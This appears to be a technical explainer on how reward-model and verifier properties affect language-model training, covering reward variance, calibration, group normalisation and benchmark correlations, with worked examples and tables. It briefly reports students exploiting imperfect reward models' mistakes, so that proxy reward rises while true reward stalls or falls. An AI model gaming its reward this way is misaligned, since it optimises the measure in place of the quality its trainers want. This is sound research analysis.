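| AUC | 0.946 | 0.862 |
| Brier score | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0.102 | 0.270 |
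| Accuracy, best of 4 | 37.7% | 38.5% |

The division is the likely cause. If all four rollouts give the same wrong answer and the verifier scores each at 0.02, weighted voting gives that answer a confidence of 1. The scores for each problem's distinct answers add up to 1 even when every answer is wrong, which removes most of the information about difficulty. AUC, Brier score and ECE therefore get worse when computed across many problems. Dividing all of a problem's scores by the same number keeps their order, so it doesn't change which answer is chosen, and adding up the votes can improve that choice.

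Kim and colleagues attribute their verifier's better selection to better calibration. Better discrimination within problems is a more precise explanation, because recalibrating the scores with any strictly increasing function would leave every choice the same. The same reasoning applies to their early-stopping method, which ends generation when any answer's score passes a threshold. On the MATH benchmark, this method matched the best baseline's peak accuracy in about half the time. They plotted accuracy against time for every threshold, and a strictly increasing rescaling would only change which threshold produces each point on that curve. Calibration becomes important when a developer has to choose the threshold in advance.

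## A reward model that ranks perfectly and teaches slowly

Dividing all of a verifier's scores by 100 never changes which rollout scores highest, but it can make a student learn far more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model, whose scores serve as rewards in training, can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve a student. In the paper's experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model improved students more slowly than reward models that got at least a third of the pairs wrong.

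### How low variance slows training

For a given problem, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the student writes output $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that output and $\bar r$ the student's average reward. The reward variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $y'$ is a second, independent output for the same problem. It depends on the student as well as the reward model, because an output that the student almost never writes adds almost nothing to the variance.

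The effect on training is easiest to see if every possible output has its own adjustable logit $\theta_y$, with $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r).$$

The absolute values of these derivatives add up to the reward's average distance from its mean, and that average never exceeds the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the sum is at most 0.01, even when the ranking is perfect.

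The main step of the proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small too, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The student's parameters therefore move slowly, and no measure of its outputs, including their true quality, can change much. For a general language model, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training problems. Dividing all rewards by ten divides $v$ by 100, which makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long, or ten times as long with separate logits.

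Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, yet a model trained with it learns quickly. It gives one good output a reward of 1 and all others rewards close to 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, only 0.2% of pairs are in the right order, but the mistakes barely matter because they involve nearly equal rewards. The good output can't be too rare, since the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to its initial probability.

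These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparison of the two reward models also assumes separate logits. The proofs apply only to training. For best-of-n selection, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 against widely spread scores

Suppose a student has eight equally likely rollouts, four of which succeed. A narrow scorer gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49. A wide scorer gives the successes 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 and the failures 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so it ranks 3 of the 16 success–failure pairs in the wrong order.

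A policy-gradient step changes each rollout's logit in proportion to its score minus the average, which is 0.5 for both scorers. For simplicity, this example sets the change equal to that difference. With the narrow scorer, the step raises the logit of each success by 0.01 and lowers that of each failure by 0.01. With the wide scorer, it raises the logits of three successes by 0.2 to 0.4, but lowers that of one success by 0.3 and raises that of one failure by 0.1.

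| | Narrow scorer | Wide scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy and AUC | 1 | 0.813 |
| Kendall's τ without tied pairs | 1 | 0.625 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.546 |
| Point-biserial correlation | 1 | 0.548 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.175 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.010 | 0.274 |
| Covariance of score and outcome | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Success rate after one step | 50.5% | 57.9% |
| Success rate after one step, scores divided by their standard deviation | 88.1% | 77.3% |

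In the first step, the wide scorer raises the success rate by 7.9 points and the narrow one by 0.5. If every later step changed the logits by the same amounts as the first, the wide scorer would bring the success rate to 96% in ten steps, and the narrow one would need about 162 steps to reach the same rate.

For small steps, the gain in success rate is proportional to the covariance between score and outcome. This covariance equals the point-biserial correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the scores and the outcomes, so a useful reward needs scores that vary and correlate with success.

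Five of the six metrics are unaffected by the difference in spread. They would still give the narrow scorer a perfect result if its scores were 0.499 and 0.501. Only the Brier score is better for the wide scorer, because the covariance is one of its components. But the Brier score also depends on the average score, which doesn't affect the policy gradient. A more direct check is the gap between the mean scores of successes and failures on the same problem, measured in the units that training will use.

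A bad ranking does more harm when the scores are more spread out. If we reverse the signs of the logit changes, the wide scorer lowers the success rate from 50% to 43.1%, while the narrow scorer lowers it only to 49.5%.

### Experiments with six reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated responses, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the student's own outputs and UltraFeedback's responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt correct.

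| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on student's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% student outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken rewards | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 when pooled across all prompts, so the reward variance is the share of the total variance that lies between outputs for the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is only about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't help the student choose a better response.

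The students learned through RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output with others for the same prompt. Training on the perfectly accurate model with shrunken rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. This advantage didn't last because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could then fall as the student exploited their mistakes.

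Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller student, Pythia-1B, and correlated the properties of the six reward models with the gains after one epoch:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Accuracy on student's outputs and gain in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
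| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The correlations with the training reward are high partly because, when two reward models cause the same change in a student, the one whose scores vary more will usually show the larger gain. The correlations with the true reward are more informative, but only the first is strong, and even 0.83 is imprecise with only six reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain best in all four experiments, as we would expect if training depends on the covariance.

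The reason the student learned slowly from the perfectly accurate model also limits the result. The model's rewards on half of the prompts were a thousandth of their original size, so the student received almost no signal there. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which would undo nearly all of the shrinkage, but the GRPO runs didn't include this reward model.

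### The best reward model depends on the student

A reward model may separate one student's typical outputs well but give another's nearly equal scores. To test whether this matters, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several students. The table shows the average gain in true reward over three runs and each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs.

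| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model comes first for each student, although the top two for Pythia-1B are practically tied. RM-Tulu trained the best Llama-3.2-1B student despite its low benchmark score. But on that student's own outputs, it was as accurate as GRM-Llama, at 0.737, and had slightly higher variance.

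High reward variance can do harm when a reward model ranks poorly. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three students and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was the least accurate on the students' outputs. On a larger student, Pythia-2.8B, its own reward rose by 0.583 and the true reward by only 0.094. With GRM-Llama, the reward model's own reward rose by 0.288 and the true reward by 0.167.

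Variance and accuracy together don't explain every result. On Pythia-1B's outputs, GRM-Gemma and GRM-Llama had the same accuracy, 0.700, and GRM-Gemma had the lower variance, 0.405 against 0.528. Yet GRM-Gemma trained the better student, and its lead was larger with GRPO, 0.131 to 0.067. If those runs also used two outputs per prompt, as the implementation notes suggest, dividing by the standard deviation left almost no information except which output scored higher. The difference must then come from which pairs each reward model got wrong, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

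The effect of a reward model's error can depend on how common the misjudged output is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that mediocre outputs can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose a student writes failing programs 60% of the time, half-working ones 39% and correct ones 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. By the gradient formula, the half-working programs get a push of 0.115 and the correct ones 0.008. If a reward model scores the half-working programs 0, their push becomes slightly negative and the correct programs' push rises to 0.010. This mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but helps the student learn to write correct programs.

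### Group normalisation and noise

In the eight-rollout example, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores scales the narrow scorer's values up to +1 for successes and −1 for failures. One step then raises the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 77.3% for the wide scorer. With this division, the first-step gain is proportional to the point-biserial correlation times the standard deviation of the outcomes, so on the same rollouts the scorer with the higher correlation produces the larger gain.

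Normalisation also enlarges meaningless differences between scores. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group of $G$ rollouts always add up to $G-1$, unless all the scores are equal. If seven rollouts score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the last gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, the same as if one rollout had succeeded and seven had failed.

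This is a particular risk on problems where every rollout fails. A binary verifier produces no update there, but a teacher's scores nearly always differ a little, and normalisation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. Developers can't detect this with within-prompt AUC because it is undefined on such problems.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. After normalisation, noise makes up $\tau^2/(\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$ of the variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would make up 80% of the variance in the narrow scorer's scores and 0.5% in the wide scorer's. If the noise were normally distributed, it would also lower the narrow scorer's expected AUC to about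 0.76, so ranking metrics can detect this problem on mixed groups. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for sampled gradients, where the minimum noise after normalisation is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward model's scores, with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, which fits the explanation, since those rewards contained no noise to enlarge.

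According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. A compromise is to divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which corrects a reward model's overall scale but keeps advantages small in groups with nearly uniform rewards. This can happen even when the tiny differences between rewards are correct, as in the experiment with shrunken rewards.

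Multiplying all rewards by a constant is simpler, but Razin and colleagues warn that this can amplify noise in the sampled gradients, and it didn't change the trends in their preliminary tests. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards to raise their variance, and reports faster training and better students. The theorem doesn't explain that gain, because it guarantees slow training when reward variance is low but doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high. Independent noise also leaves the rewards' expected covariance with success unchanged.

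### Which metrics predicted results after training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked its metrics against the performance of trained students. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the responses, and the one each model scored highest was paired with another of the 16 as the preferred response. The students were trained on these pairs with DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the students' answers.

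Pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the students' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Among metrics based on correct answers, AUC and accuracy did best. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many metrics biases the estimate upward.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ had almost no correlation with the Arena scores, but this isn't evidence against using them on rollouts. In this benchmark, they compare rankings of 20 language models. A reward model can rank those models well on average and still often choose the wrong response to a particular prompt. The results on hard prompts that Frick, Li and colleagues published in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary, include a clear example:

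| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | ρ over 20 models | Brier score | Student's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1173 |

The untrained student scored 1178. Skywork has the highest ρ and shares the lowest Brier score, but its student did no better than the untrained one. Across all nine reward models, accuracy on these prompts has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score, compared with −0.05 for ρ and −0.06 for the Brier score. The Brier score here also concerns comparisons between language models.

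The experiment can't test whether reward variance matters, because DPO used only the order of each reward model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 0.001 would have produced the same training pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger update that includes policy-gradient training. The benchmark mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. The scores were much weaker predictors for 17 students trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Very low scores went with worse students, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

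Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor students when they came from a different base model than the student or had learned from different prompts. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the student, although Malik and colleagues didn't test whether low reward variance was the cause. One part of their benchmark, on questions with several right answers, does check whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

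Accuracy can also overrate a reward model that chooses the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before their verdict. The accuracy of the verdict alone only weakly predicted how well the trained students performed. A score that also required a sound explanation had a correlation of 0.947 with student performance on one benchmark.
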